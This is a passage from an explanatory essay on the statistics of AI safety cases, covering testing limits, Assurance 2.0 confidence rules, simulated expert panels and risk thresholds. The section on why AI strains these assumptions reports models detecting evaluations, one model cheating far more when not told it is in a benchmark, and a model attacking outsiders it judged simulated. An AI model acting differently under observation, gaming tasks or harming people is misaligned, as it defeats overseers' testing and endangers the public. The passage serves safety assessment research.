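A log without alarms is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a log without failures, and the difference may be growing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

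### The rule of three

Suppose testers run a system $n$ times under the conditions of real use and see no failures. If each trial fails with probability $f$, independently of the others, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $f$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad n\ln(1-f) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

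For small $f$, $\ln(1-f)$ is very close to $-f$, so

$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean trials the bound is 1%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. At 99% confidence, the bound is higher, about $4.6/n$. A single failure raises the 95% bound to about $4.7/n$, so the testers would need about 4.7 million trials, with no second failure, to support a bound of one in a million.

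A developer can run three million automated prompts, but a one-in-a-million failure rate would still mean 1,000 failures a day for a service that handles a billion requests a day. Buhl and colleagues' sketch sets a limit of one chance in ten million a year of an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Showing that a system meets that limit would take 30 million years of operation without such an event.

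The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to $6/n$. The assumption that trials are independent matters even more. Testers who produce three million prompts by rewording 3,000 originals may have little more evidence than 3,000 independent trials would give, in which case the bound is about one in a thousand.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if a cautious assessor suspects that tests are not independent, a longer run of passes can eventually lower their confidence in a bound on the failure rate. If the software has even a small failure rate, a very long run of passes is hard to explain with independent tests. The assessor comes to suspect that the tests are repeating one another, in which case a thousand passes provide about as much evidence as one. This doesn't happen if the assessor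 thinks the software might be perfect, because that would explain the run just as well.

### A billion hours of testing

Engineers ran into the limits of testing long before frontier AI. In aviation, the limit on catastrophic failures covers the whole operational life of all airplanes of a type. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) estimate this at 100 million to a billion flights averaging about 90 minutes, which requires a failure rate of at most about $10^{-9}$ per hour.

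After $n$ hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another $n$ hours without one is only about 50%. One way to get this figure is to treat all failure rates as equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving $m$ more hours is then $n/(n+m)$, which is one half when $m = n$. So a tester would need about a billion failure-free hours, or around 115,000 years, to have even odds of another billion without a failure. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. To get a 95% upper bound of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, the tester would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, by the rule of three.

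### What prior confidence adds

Regulators nevertheless certify airliners, and the safety record of these aircraft supports the practice. Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is that assessors do have other information. Before the final tests, they already have good reason to believe that the software contains no critical faults, or very few. The calculation behind this appears in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). Let $p$ be the probability that the software has no faults and $f$ the chance of failure in each use if it does have faults. For $n$ independent uses,

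$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ uses}) = p + (1-p)(1-f)^n.$$

The first term covers software without faults, which never fails. The second covers faulty software that survives all $n$ uses. As $n$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $p$. The table shows the chance of no failure when $f$ is one in a thousand.

| Uses | $p = 0$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
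| 100 | 90% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 68% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 50% | 95% |

In practice nobody knows $f$. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method Bloomfield and Rushby rely on, deals with this by assuming whatever value would make the prediction worst. Suppose the software has already run for $n$ hours without failure. The chance that it survives another $10n$ hours is

$$\frac{p + (1-p)(1-f)^{11n}}{p + (1-p)(1-f)^{n}}.$$

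If $p$ is 0.95, this is at least about 96%, whatever $f$ is. If $p$ is 0.5, the minimum is about 60%, and if $p$ is zero there is no useful minimum. With $p$ at 0.95, nearly all the assurance comes from the prior confidence, because the assessor could already count on at least a 95% chance of survival before the first test, and the clean record raised that minimum by little more than one percentage point.

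Bloomfield and Rushby add that a new aircraft type initially needs only enough assurance for the first few months and the first few airplanes, not for the fleet's whole life. Experience with those airplanes then supports the next step. They estimate that with this approach, assessors might need only about 10,000 hours of initial testing instead of a billion.

One failure undoes much of this, because it shows that the software has faults, and the first term of the formula disappears. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows the effect over a very long future. The chance of survival that an assessor can guarantee levels off at the probability that the software has no faults if the record is clean, but falls towards zero if the record includes any failure. When a nuclear safety system fails a test, engineers typically take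 it offline, fix it and begin testing again, and the earlier passes no longer count as part of an unbroken clean run.

### Why AI strains these assumptions

Bloomfield and Rushby think justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. They were writing mainly about traditional systems such as flight controls, and nobody understands a large language model that well. For some properties, $p$ is practically zero. For example, AISI's red-teamers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, so an assessor can assign little probability to a new model having no such weakness. When $p$ is zero, the survival formula reduces to $(1-f)^n$, and the assessor can rely only on the number of failure-free trials.

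The failure rate $f$ also depends on what people ask the model. If a dangerous failure occurs only with a kind of request that makes up 0.1% of the tests, three million tests contain just 3,000 such requests. Passing all of them bounds the failure rate for those requests at one in a thousand. If such requests are ten times as common in real use, the bound on the overall failure rate calculated from the tests no longer holds. New tools and new instructions can change the rate too.

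Adversaries create a different problem because they look for failures. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. Three million randomly chosen prompts would have about a 0.3% chance of including one. An attacker might find one in an afternoon, reuse it and share it with others, and the safeguards would then fail almost every time for those attackers. An average over random prompts therefore doesn't measure this threat. The time a skilled team needs to find a jailbreak is a more useful measure, although it depends on the team, and a determined attacker may have weeks to search.

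Finally, a model may recognize a test and behave differently in it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. If that suspicion always changed the model's behavior, only the other 4% of cases would show how it acts when it suspects nothing. Only 120,000 of three million clean tests would then be useful, and the bound would rise from one in a million to one in 40,000.

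That calculation is probably too pessimistic for most behavior, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the thought. It is less clear how often models do act on it. Anthropic looked for test awareness that shaped a substantive choice, using tools that read a model's internal states. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold for this in 43% of audit transcripts, and three earlier models reached it in 32% to 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these percentages don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

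A small experiment gives more direct evidence about one kind of misbehavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. A developer who had seen only the second result would have underestimated cheating in the original setting almost fivefold. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

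Models also make the opposite mistake and take real people for simulated ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI test in which Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This seems right, and it means that when a model suspects a test, bad behavior is much stronger evidence against it than good behavior is in its favor.

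### Driverless cars

For driverless cars, mileage and crash records allow direct statistical estimates. In September 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo reported that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. It calculated that they had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 actual crashes against an expected 1,026. If crashes are independent, chance alone would move the actual count by about 14% either way, so the reduction would still be roughly 79% to 85%. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

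An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large difference. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Comparing Waymo with human drivers is harder than counting Waymo's own crashes, because a fair comparison has to match the roads and conditions and include the same kinds of crash on both sides. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. But even if human drivers would have had only half as many injury crashes as Waymo estimates, the reduction would still be about 64%.

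These estimates are possible because injury crashes are fairly common and hard to miss, and the company knows how far its cars have driven. The data also come from the same streets where people use the cars. Similar conditions hold for some frequent, minor AI failures, but not for catastrophes.

Even 271 million miles is little evidence about the rarest crashes. American drivers have somewhat more than one fatality per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, 271 million miles without a death would give an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million, close to the human rate. The mileage also gives almost no information about a software fault that could make the whole fleet fail on the same day, because such a failure might never have had the chance to occur.

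## How much confidence does the whole argument deserve?

A safety case relies on many pieces of evidence and steps of reasoning, and an assessor may have a little doubt about each one. These doubts add up, so a case can deserve little confidence even if every claim in it looks solid. Engineers have proposed more than a dozen ways to calculate confidence in a whole case but have not settled on one. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) introduced one of the most developed approaches, which researchers have since applied to part of an AI safety case.

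### Logic first, numbers last

Assessors who use Assurance 2.0 first check that every step of the argument is deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim they support must be true. Suppose a developer argues that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. The conclusion follows only if there are no other hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby would ask the developer to state this condition as a side-claim and support it separately, for example with the record of a careful hazard analysis. The conclusion still isn't certain, because the evidence or the side-claim might be wrong, but reviewers know where to look for the error.

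The method also separates a measurement from its interpretation. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in planes that returned from combat and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The data left out the planes that never came back, so they supported the claim that a plane can survive heavy damage to its fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armor where there were no holes. Armoring the fuselage because it had more holes would have been a mistake, and an AI developer could make a similar one by going straight from "the model failed these tasks" to "the model lacks this ability".

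Assessors then consider how well the evidence separates the claim from its opposite. One measure, which dates from wartime codebreaking, is

$$\log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)},$$

where $C$ is the claim and $E$ the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmless model fails a test of some dangerous skill 95% of the time. If a dangerous model fails it only 5% of the time, a failed test is 19 times as likely to come from a harmless model. But if dangerous models often hide the skill and fail half the time, the ratio is only 1.9, and the same failed test is weak evidence.

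The next step after checking the logic is to search for defeaters. A defeater can be evidence that a claim is false, a doubt about the quality of the evidence for it, or an objection that the claim does not follow from that evidence. Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it challenges and every claim that rests on that claim count as unsupported. The developer can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt after showing that the risk is negligible. Small doubts also need to be assessed together. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten unresolved warnings from a code-checking tool might be acceptable where a hundred would not be. The search ends when the assessors are confident that no credible new information would change their decision.

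Developers are poorly placed to find flaws in their own safety case because they want it to succeed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend several rounds of review, first by the team, then by colleagues on other teams, and finally by external reviewers whose job is to attack the argument. They compare this to a trial, where the prosecution and the defense are both biased but the contest between them tends to produce a fair verdict. They also cite an external review of a missile defense system that found a risk of inadvertent launch.

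Bloomfield and Rushby insist on assigning probabilities only after a case has passed both stages, because they think probability is a poor tool for judging whether an argument is sound. They use it instead to grade confidence in sound cases. One sound case may have much more testing behind it than another, and a developer may want to know how much confidence the extra testing adds.

### Seven components at 99.3%

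Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fragment of a published safety case template about cyber misuse. The fragment claims that if a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack appears, the developer will detect it and take the AI system offline within seven days. It has three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- Staff revise the safety case within five days of detection.
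- The system goes offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

Each of the three subclaims needs evidence and a side-claim (for example, that a rehearsal of the emergency shutdown was realistic), which makes six components. The seventh is a side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay.

At the time, Assurance 2.0 offered two rules for combining confidence. If $c_i$ is the confidence in component $i$, the product rule is

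$$c = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n,$$

and the sum-of-doubts rule is

$$c = 1 - \left[(1-c_1) + (1-c_2) + \dots + (1-c_n)\right],$$

with any negative result set to zero. The product rule assumes that the components are independent. The sum of doubts makes no such assumption and gives the lowest confidence consistent with the inputs, which would be correct if no two doubts could be true at once.

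Barrett and colleagues then calculated how much confidence each of the seven components would need for the whole fragment to reach 95%, assuming the same figure for all seven. Under the product rule, $p^7 = 0.95$, so $p = 0.9927$. Under the sum of doubts, the seven doubts can total at most 5%, so each can be at most $0.05/7$, or 0.71%, and $p = 0.9929$. Both rules require about 99.3% confidence in every component. The table shows results for other values and for a larger case with 100 components.

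| Confidence in each component | 7 components, product | 7 components, sum of doubts | 100 components, product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% | 0.6% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 90% |

Barrett and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to reach 99.3% confidence in any claim in the fragment, and a full safety case would be much larger. Detection is especially doubtful, because attackers work to avoid it and some exploit software flaws for long periods before anyone notices. With illustrative figures of 48% for detection, 81% for revision and 56% for shutdown, the product is about 22%. The three doubts add up to 115%, so the other rule gives zero.

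The team also found a problem that better arithmetic would not solve. The template included monitoring because nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that do not exist yet. If some doubt remains about the monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the risk from that doubt. The developer would then have to estimate the harm from attacks nobody has thought of, which monitoring was supposed to make unnecessary. The team suggests that developers might instead argue that society could withstand such an attack, which would need a different kind of evidence.

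Both rules also penalize thoroughness. Every added claim lowers the result unless confidence in it is 100%, so a developer could raise the result by leaving an assumption unstated. Assurance 2.0 allows assessors to adjust the result upward by hand when a case proceeds in small, well-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues note that these adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to compare.

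### Fifty simulated experts

The rules require a probability for every component, but often there are no data. For example, there is no record of how often AI companies take a profitable system offline within a day of learning that its safety case has failed. Barrett and colleagues experimented with a panel of 50 simulated experts, each a copy of OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini playing one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst.

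The panel followed the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing a summary of everyone's answers. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final probability was an average that gave more weight to experts whose answers had varied less from round to round, although a stable answer can still be wrong.

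The team tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, which were published after the model's training data ended and had known outcomes by the time of the test. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the human forecasters on Metaculus and better calibrated, meaning that they matched more closely how often the events happened. The simulated experts also tended to be wrong on the questions where they disagreed most, although this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

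Good calibration is limited evidence of forecasting skill. If 40 of the 100 answers were "yes", a forecaster who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions. The questions also concerned public events, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to predicting whether a particular company would follow its own emergency plan.

The team then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold. The panel gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the worry that developers have an incentive not to shut systems down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme to defeat the fine-tuning in its evaluation. If the eight were independent, the chance that none of them holds would be about 0.03%. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the template to remove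 or reduce most of these problems, so the figures describe an unfinished draft. When they repeated the exercise ten times, each estimate varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. They consider this consistency an advantage over human panels, but ten runs of one model will tend to repeat the same errors, so agreement among them is poor evidence of accuracy.

### A different rule for each kind of step

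In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use. Both rules produce very low confidence in the top claim of any large argument, and neither takes much account of how the parts support the conclusion. In the revised method, assessors still require every subclaim to be true when they check the logic, but when they calculate confidence, they choose a rule for each step based on why that step has several subclaims.

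One reason is to support the same claim in different ways. Suppose a developer claims that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that never runs in normal operation but that a fault might activate. Testing gives 95% confidence in this, and static analysis, an automated inspection of the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods would fail independently, doubt remains only where both have missed the problem:

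$$0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.005.$$

The combined confidence is therefore 99.5%. The calculation then multiplies this by the assessor's confidence in the side-claim that the two methods are sufficiently independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is $0.995 \times 0.9$, or about 89.5%.

This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so the static analysis seems to have made matters worse. The drop occurs because the multiplication gives the argument no credit at all if independence fails, although the test results would still be there. Even if the static analysis added nothing in that event, confidence would be 95%, and a fairer total would be

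$$0.9 \times 99.5\% + 0.1 \times 95\% \approx 99\%.$$

The 89.5% figure is best read as a very conservative lower bound. Bloomfield and Rushby take it to show that a second kind of evidence adds little if its independence from the first is in doubt.

The 99.5% figure may also be too high, because each of the two original figures includes whatever the assessor believed beforehand. If the assessor started at 50%, Bayes' theorem gives 99.4% for the two results together, close to the 99.5% from multiplying the doubts. But if the assessor started at 90%, the static analysis changed nothing, and the combined figure is only 95%. This is a good reason to work out how much each piece of evidence should change the assessor's confidence before combining them. The assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent is also hard to defend for AI, since a model that recognizes tests could distort both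 benchmark scores and red-team results.

Other steps divide the problem into separate situations. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, including both together. Confidence that the system handles these situations is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is

$$0.6 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 90.5\%.$$

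With 99% confidence that the division is complete and has no overlaps, the result is 89.6%. This figure is sensible if exactly one of the situations will arise and the weights are their probabilities. The probability that all three subclaims are true is lower, because it cannot exceed 80%, the confidence in the weakest subclaim. Someone deciding whether the system can handle everything it may meet over several years should therefore consider that lower probability as well.

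The product rule is still correct for a serial chain, in which each step depends on the one before. The cyber fragment is such a chain, because staff can revise the safety case only after monitoring has detected an attack, and the shutdown comes after both. As with the stages of an attack in a risk model, the rule multiplies the confidence in each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the definitions of the subclaims already include this condition, so they conclude that 22% is the exact result for those inputs rather than a pessimistic approximation.

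The next table uses an example of theirs to compare the rules. It has three subclaims, with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| Rule | When it applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | The assessor does not know how the doubts are related | 55% |
| Product | The claim needs all three, and they are independent | 61% |
| Serial chain | Each builds on the last, with 89% for the second and 95% for the third once the earlier ones hold | 76% |
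| Average | They cover separate situations of equal weight | 85% |
| Weighted average | They cover separate situations with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| Highest value | The strongest line of evidence covers everything the others cover | 90% |
| Product of doubts | They are independent lines of evidence for one claim | 99.7% |

The choice of rule can move the result from 55% to 99.7%, far more than a small error in any of the inputs would. A developer who wants a high figure could describe the subclaims as independent lines of evidence, so reviewers need to check the reason for each rule before they look at the result. For steps with more complex dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building a Bayesian network by hand.

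Some researchers prefer not to express confidence as a single probability. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) uses subjective logic, in which an assessor divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. This distinguishes an assessor who has seen strong evidence on both sides from one who has seen almost none, although both might answer "50%". Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods suit Assurance 2.0 poorly, because they include evidence against a claim in the calculation instead of dealing with it beforehand.

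### Implausible results

Researchers at NASA had already found serious faults in earlier methods. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of them. They changed some of the inputs in the inventors' published worked examples, looking for results that no sensible assessor would accept, and found them for nine methods. The other three had no published example suitable for the test.

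One of the nine methods used a Bayesian network to calculate confidence that a system was safe, on the grounds that engineers had eliminated the hazards on a list. With 85% confidence that the list was complete, confidence in safety was 89.5%. Graydon and Holloway reduced the 85% to 0.1%, which means the assessor is almost certain that the list is missing something. Confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%, because the method's inventors had filled in the network's probability table so that even an incomplete list had at least an 80% chance of being adequate. They had described their own numbers as "very arbitrary".

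In another method, good evidence about many hazards could hide bad evidence about one. In an example with 21 hazards, the evidence for safety scored 0.80 out of 1. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the evidence on one hazard with evidence that mostly pointed to danger, the score fell only to 0.77. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one entry, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.08.

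Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method is not open to these counterexamples. An assessor with almost no confidence in the hazard list would reject the argument at the logic stage and never reach the calculation. Their rule also multiplies by the confidence that the list is complete. If confidence about the listed hazards is 90%, the total is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 89.9% when it is 99.9%. At 0.1% the total would be 0.09%. (Their reply gives the lowest input as 0.01%, but the NASA report has 0.1%.)

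This reply deals with the extreme cases but is less convincing for moderate ones. Suppose a step has 20 equally weighted subclaims, with 95% confidence in 19 and 60% in the other. An assessor might let the weak one pass because, as Barrett and colleagues observe, Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for how strong the evidence must be. The average confidence is 93%, although the chance that all 20 are true cannot exceed 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their new rules are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many, and they suggest keeping the older rules as a warning sign. Here the product of the confidences is 23%, and the large gap between that and the average should prompt an assessor to look for the cause.

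Bloomfield and Rushby have a better answer to the complaint that merging or splitting subclaims changes the overall confidence. If two equally weighted subclaims have confidences of 95% and 50%, the average is 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten parts and weighting all eleven entries equally raises it to 90.9%. They call this example contrived, because each part would have less evidence behind it than the whole and so deserve less confidence. The distortion also disappears if the ten parts together keep the original subclaim's weight, but the assessor then has to know how much of the risk belongs to each part, which is often disputed for AI.

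The reply doesn't answer Graydon and Holloway's main objection, that nobody has shown that such methods give trustworthy results in practice. They proposed three tests: different people who apply a method to the same argument should get similar numbers, different but acceptable arguments for the same system should also get similar numbers, and systems that score low should have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby support their revised method with reasoning and worked examples, but no experiment of this kind.

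Many practitioners are also skeptical. In 19 interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 people viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. For now, the calculations are useful for finding the weakest part of an argument or comparing two versions of it, provided the assessor follows the same rules. A result of 95% would not by itself be a good reason to release a model.

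### When the argument is wrong

Doubt about an argument can outweigh the risk claimed in it, as it did for the limit of one in ten million a year held with 95% confidence. The same calculation works for any claim. If $P_{\text{ok}}$ is the probability that the argument is correct, $R_{\text{ok}}$ the risk if it is correct and $R_{\text{not ok}}$ the risk if it is not, then the total risk is

$$R = P_{\text{ok}} R_{\text{ok}} + (1-P_{\text{ok}}) R_{\text{not ok}}.$$

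Bloomfield and Rushby take this formula from guidance on nuclear plant software by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Suppose a developer claims that the risk of a catastrophe is one in a million, and an assessor has 95% confidence in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the assessor puts the risk at 1%. Then

$$R = 0.95 \times 10^{-6} + 0.05 \times 10^{-2} \approx 5 \times 10^{-4},$$

or about one in 2,000. This is 500 times the claimed risk, and 99.8% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

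| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2,000 |
| Claimed risk falls from one in a million to one in a billion | 1 in 2,000 |
| Confidence in the argument rises from 95% to 99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk if the argument is wrong falls from 1% to 0.1% | 1 in 20,000 |

A stronger claim makes no visible difference here. More confidence in the argument helps, and so do safeguards that would limit harm if the argument failed, as long as they don't depend on the same assumptions. The fallback risk is the hardest input to estimate because it applies when the assessor's main reasoning is wrong.

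*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) had made essentially the same argument about scientific estimates of global catastrophes, using the safety of the Large Hadron Collider as its test case. It argues that when a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that figure is really the chance of disaster if the report's reasoning is sound. If there is one chance in a thousand that the reasoning is flawed, and one in a thousand that disaster follows if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

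Ord and colleagues used records of scientific error to argue that one in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for how often an argument is seriously flawed. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives may depend on it. These are only loose analogies for a safety case, but they make it hard to believe a claim of 99.99% confidence in a long and novel argument.

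Ord and colleagues also divide an argument into its theory, the model that applies the theory to the case and the calculations. Confidence in the whole is the product

$$P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C),$$

for an adequate theory, an adequate model given that theory, and correct calculations. With 99% for each, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 3%. The usual checks on a risk estimate vary the inputs or compare alternative models, and so may miss an error in the theory or the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

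When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the argument raises the overall estimate, because in absolute terms the true risk could be far higher but only slightly lower. Ord and colleagues agree that for ordinary risks, a flaw in the argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate. For a risk of 10%, the same doubt would hardly matter.

Adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is wrong. If the developer in the earlier example had two such arguments, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, there would be a 0.25% chance that both were wrong, and the total risk would fall from one in 2,000 to about one in 38,000. As with testing and static analysis, the gain depends on independence. If there is a 10% chance that the two arguments are linked so closely that they are either both right or both wrong, the total risk is about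 one in 14,000.

A developer can also make a less ambitious claim. Barrett and colleagues contrast a very strong claim, such as that a system poses no cyber risk, with a weaker one that limits the probability of a given amount of harm and may be easier to support. Suppose the developer claims only that the risk is below one in 10,000, and the assessor has 99.9% confidence in that argument. With the same fallback risk of 1%, the total risk is at most about one in 9,000, less than a quarter of the total for the claim of one in a million held with 95% confidence.

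## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?

A safety case has to argue that risk is below some limit, but nobody has settled what that limit should be for AI. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants publish numerical limits, while AI developers mostly base theirs on what a model can do. Researchers have proposed few numerical limits for AI catastrophes, and they either borrowed those from other industries or offered them as illustrations.

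### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability of a harm of a given size. A developer might promise that its model will not raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than 0.1 percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, at which specified precautions become necessary. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act uses $10^{25}$ operations to identify models that may pose "systemic risk".

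Compute is the easiest of these to measure but the least directly related to harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry association, recommends it only as a first filter, because better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, and some large models are harmless. Capability is more directly related to harm but is only one part of risk. A risk threshold also covers the other parts, if someone can estimate them.

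In 2024 Jonas Schuett of GovAI and two co-authors proposed a way to combine risk and capability thresholds. The developer sets a limit on risk, then builds a risk model to find the level of capability at which risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers check new AI models against it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five groups a year attempt a deadly attack and each has a 0.1% chance of success, so the yearly risk is about 0.5%. The developer will accept an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points. Experts judge that a model able to do one set of laboratory tasks would raise each group's chance to 0.11%, which adds 0.05 points. A model that could also do a harder set would raise it to 0.15%, which adds 0.25 points and exceeds the limit. The developer therefore sets the capability threshold at the harder tasks. A model that reaches it needs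 safeguards that remove at least 60% of the increase.

Under the proposal, risk thresholds would inform decisions but not determine them, because risk estimates are unreliable. Crossing a threshold might oblige a company to notify its board or run more tests, for example, but would not automatically block a release.

Later work has improved the tools but has not replaced this advice. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts to rate their agreement with various statements from −2 to 2. The experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22) and, more weakly, that they should help set capability thresholds (0.56). The average was exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment. Respondents from companies were slightly against basing capability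 thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others favored it (0.70).

With the risk models described earlier, SaferAI is trying to supply the middle step of the 2024 proposal. But Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that developers still mostly rely on capability thresholds that are not tied to a stated level of harm, which makes their precautions hard to calibrate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 3% for defining its risk tolerance and recommended that it state its maximum acceptable risk as a probability and a severity.

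### Limits in other industries

The table below lists official limits from aviation, nuclear power and British workplace safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out its approach in *AC 25.1309-1B*, its guidance on aircraft systems. The figures for aviation and British nuclear plants come from the regulators, as quoted by Ziosi and colleagues. The goal for core damage comes from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. The figure for large releases comes from an NRC (1998) paper, and the agency had proposed it only for further study. The workplace limits come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains how it makes decisions.

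| Activity | Limit | Unit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airliners | $10^{-9}$ | Per flight hour | Each type of failure that would prevent safe flight and landing |
| US reactors | $10^{-4}$ | Per reactor-year | Damage to the reactor core |
| US reactors (proposed for study) | $10^{-6}$ | Per reactor-year | A large release of radioactive material |
| British nuclear plants | Unacceptable above $10^{-4}$, broadly acceptable below $10^{-6}$ | Per plant-year | Death of a member of the public |
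| British workplaces, workers | Unacceptable above $10^{-3}$, broadly acceptable below $10^{-6}$ | Per person per year | Death of a worker |
| British workplaces, public | Unacceptable above $10^{-4}$, broadly acceptable below $10^{-6}$ | Per person per year | Death of someone outside the workforce |

The aviation limit is a million times lower than the British workplace limit, but this ratio overstates how much stricter aviation is, because the aviation figure covers only one type of failure for one hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, it comes from a target of one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together, divided among roughly 100 types of failure that could cause a fatal accident. A passenger who flies 100 hours a year on aircraft that just meet the target has a yearly risk of about $10^{-5}$. A pilot who flies 800 hours has a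 yearly risk of about $8 \times 10^{-5}$, which is about a twelfth of the British workplace limit.

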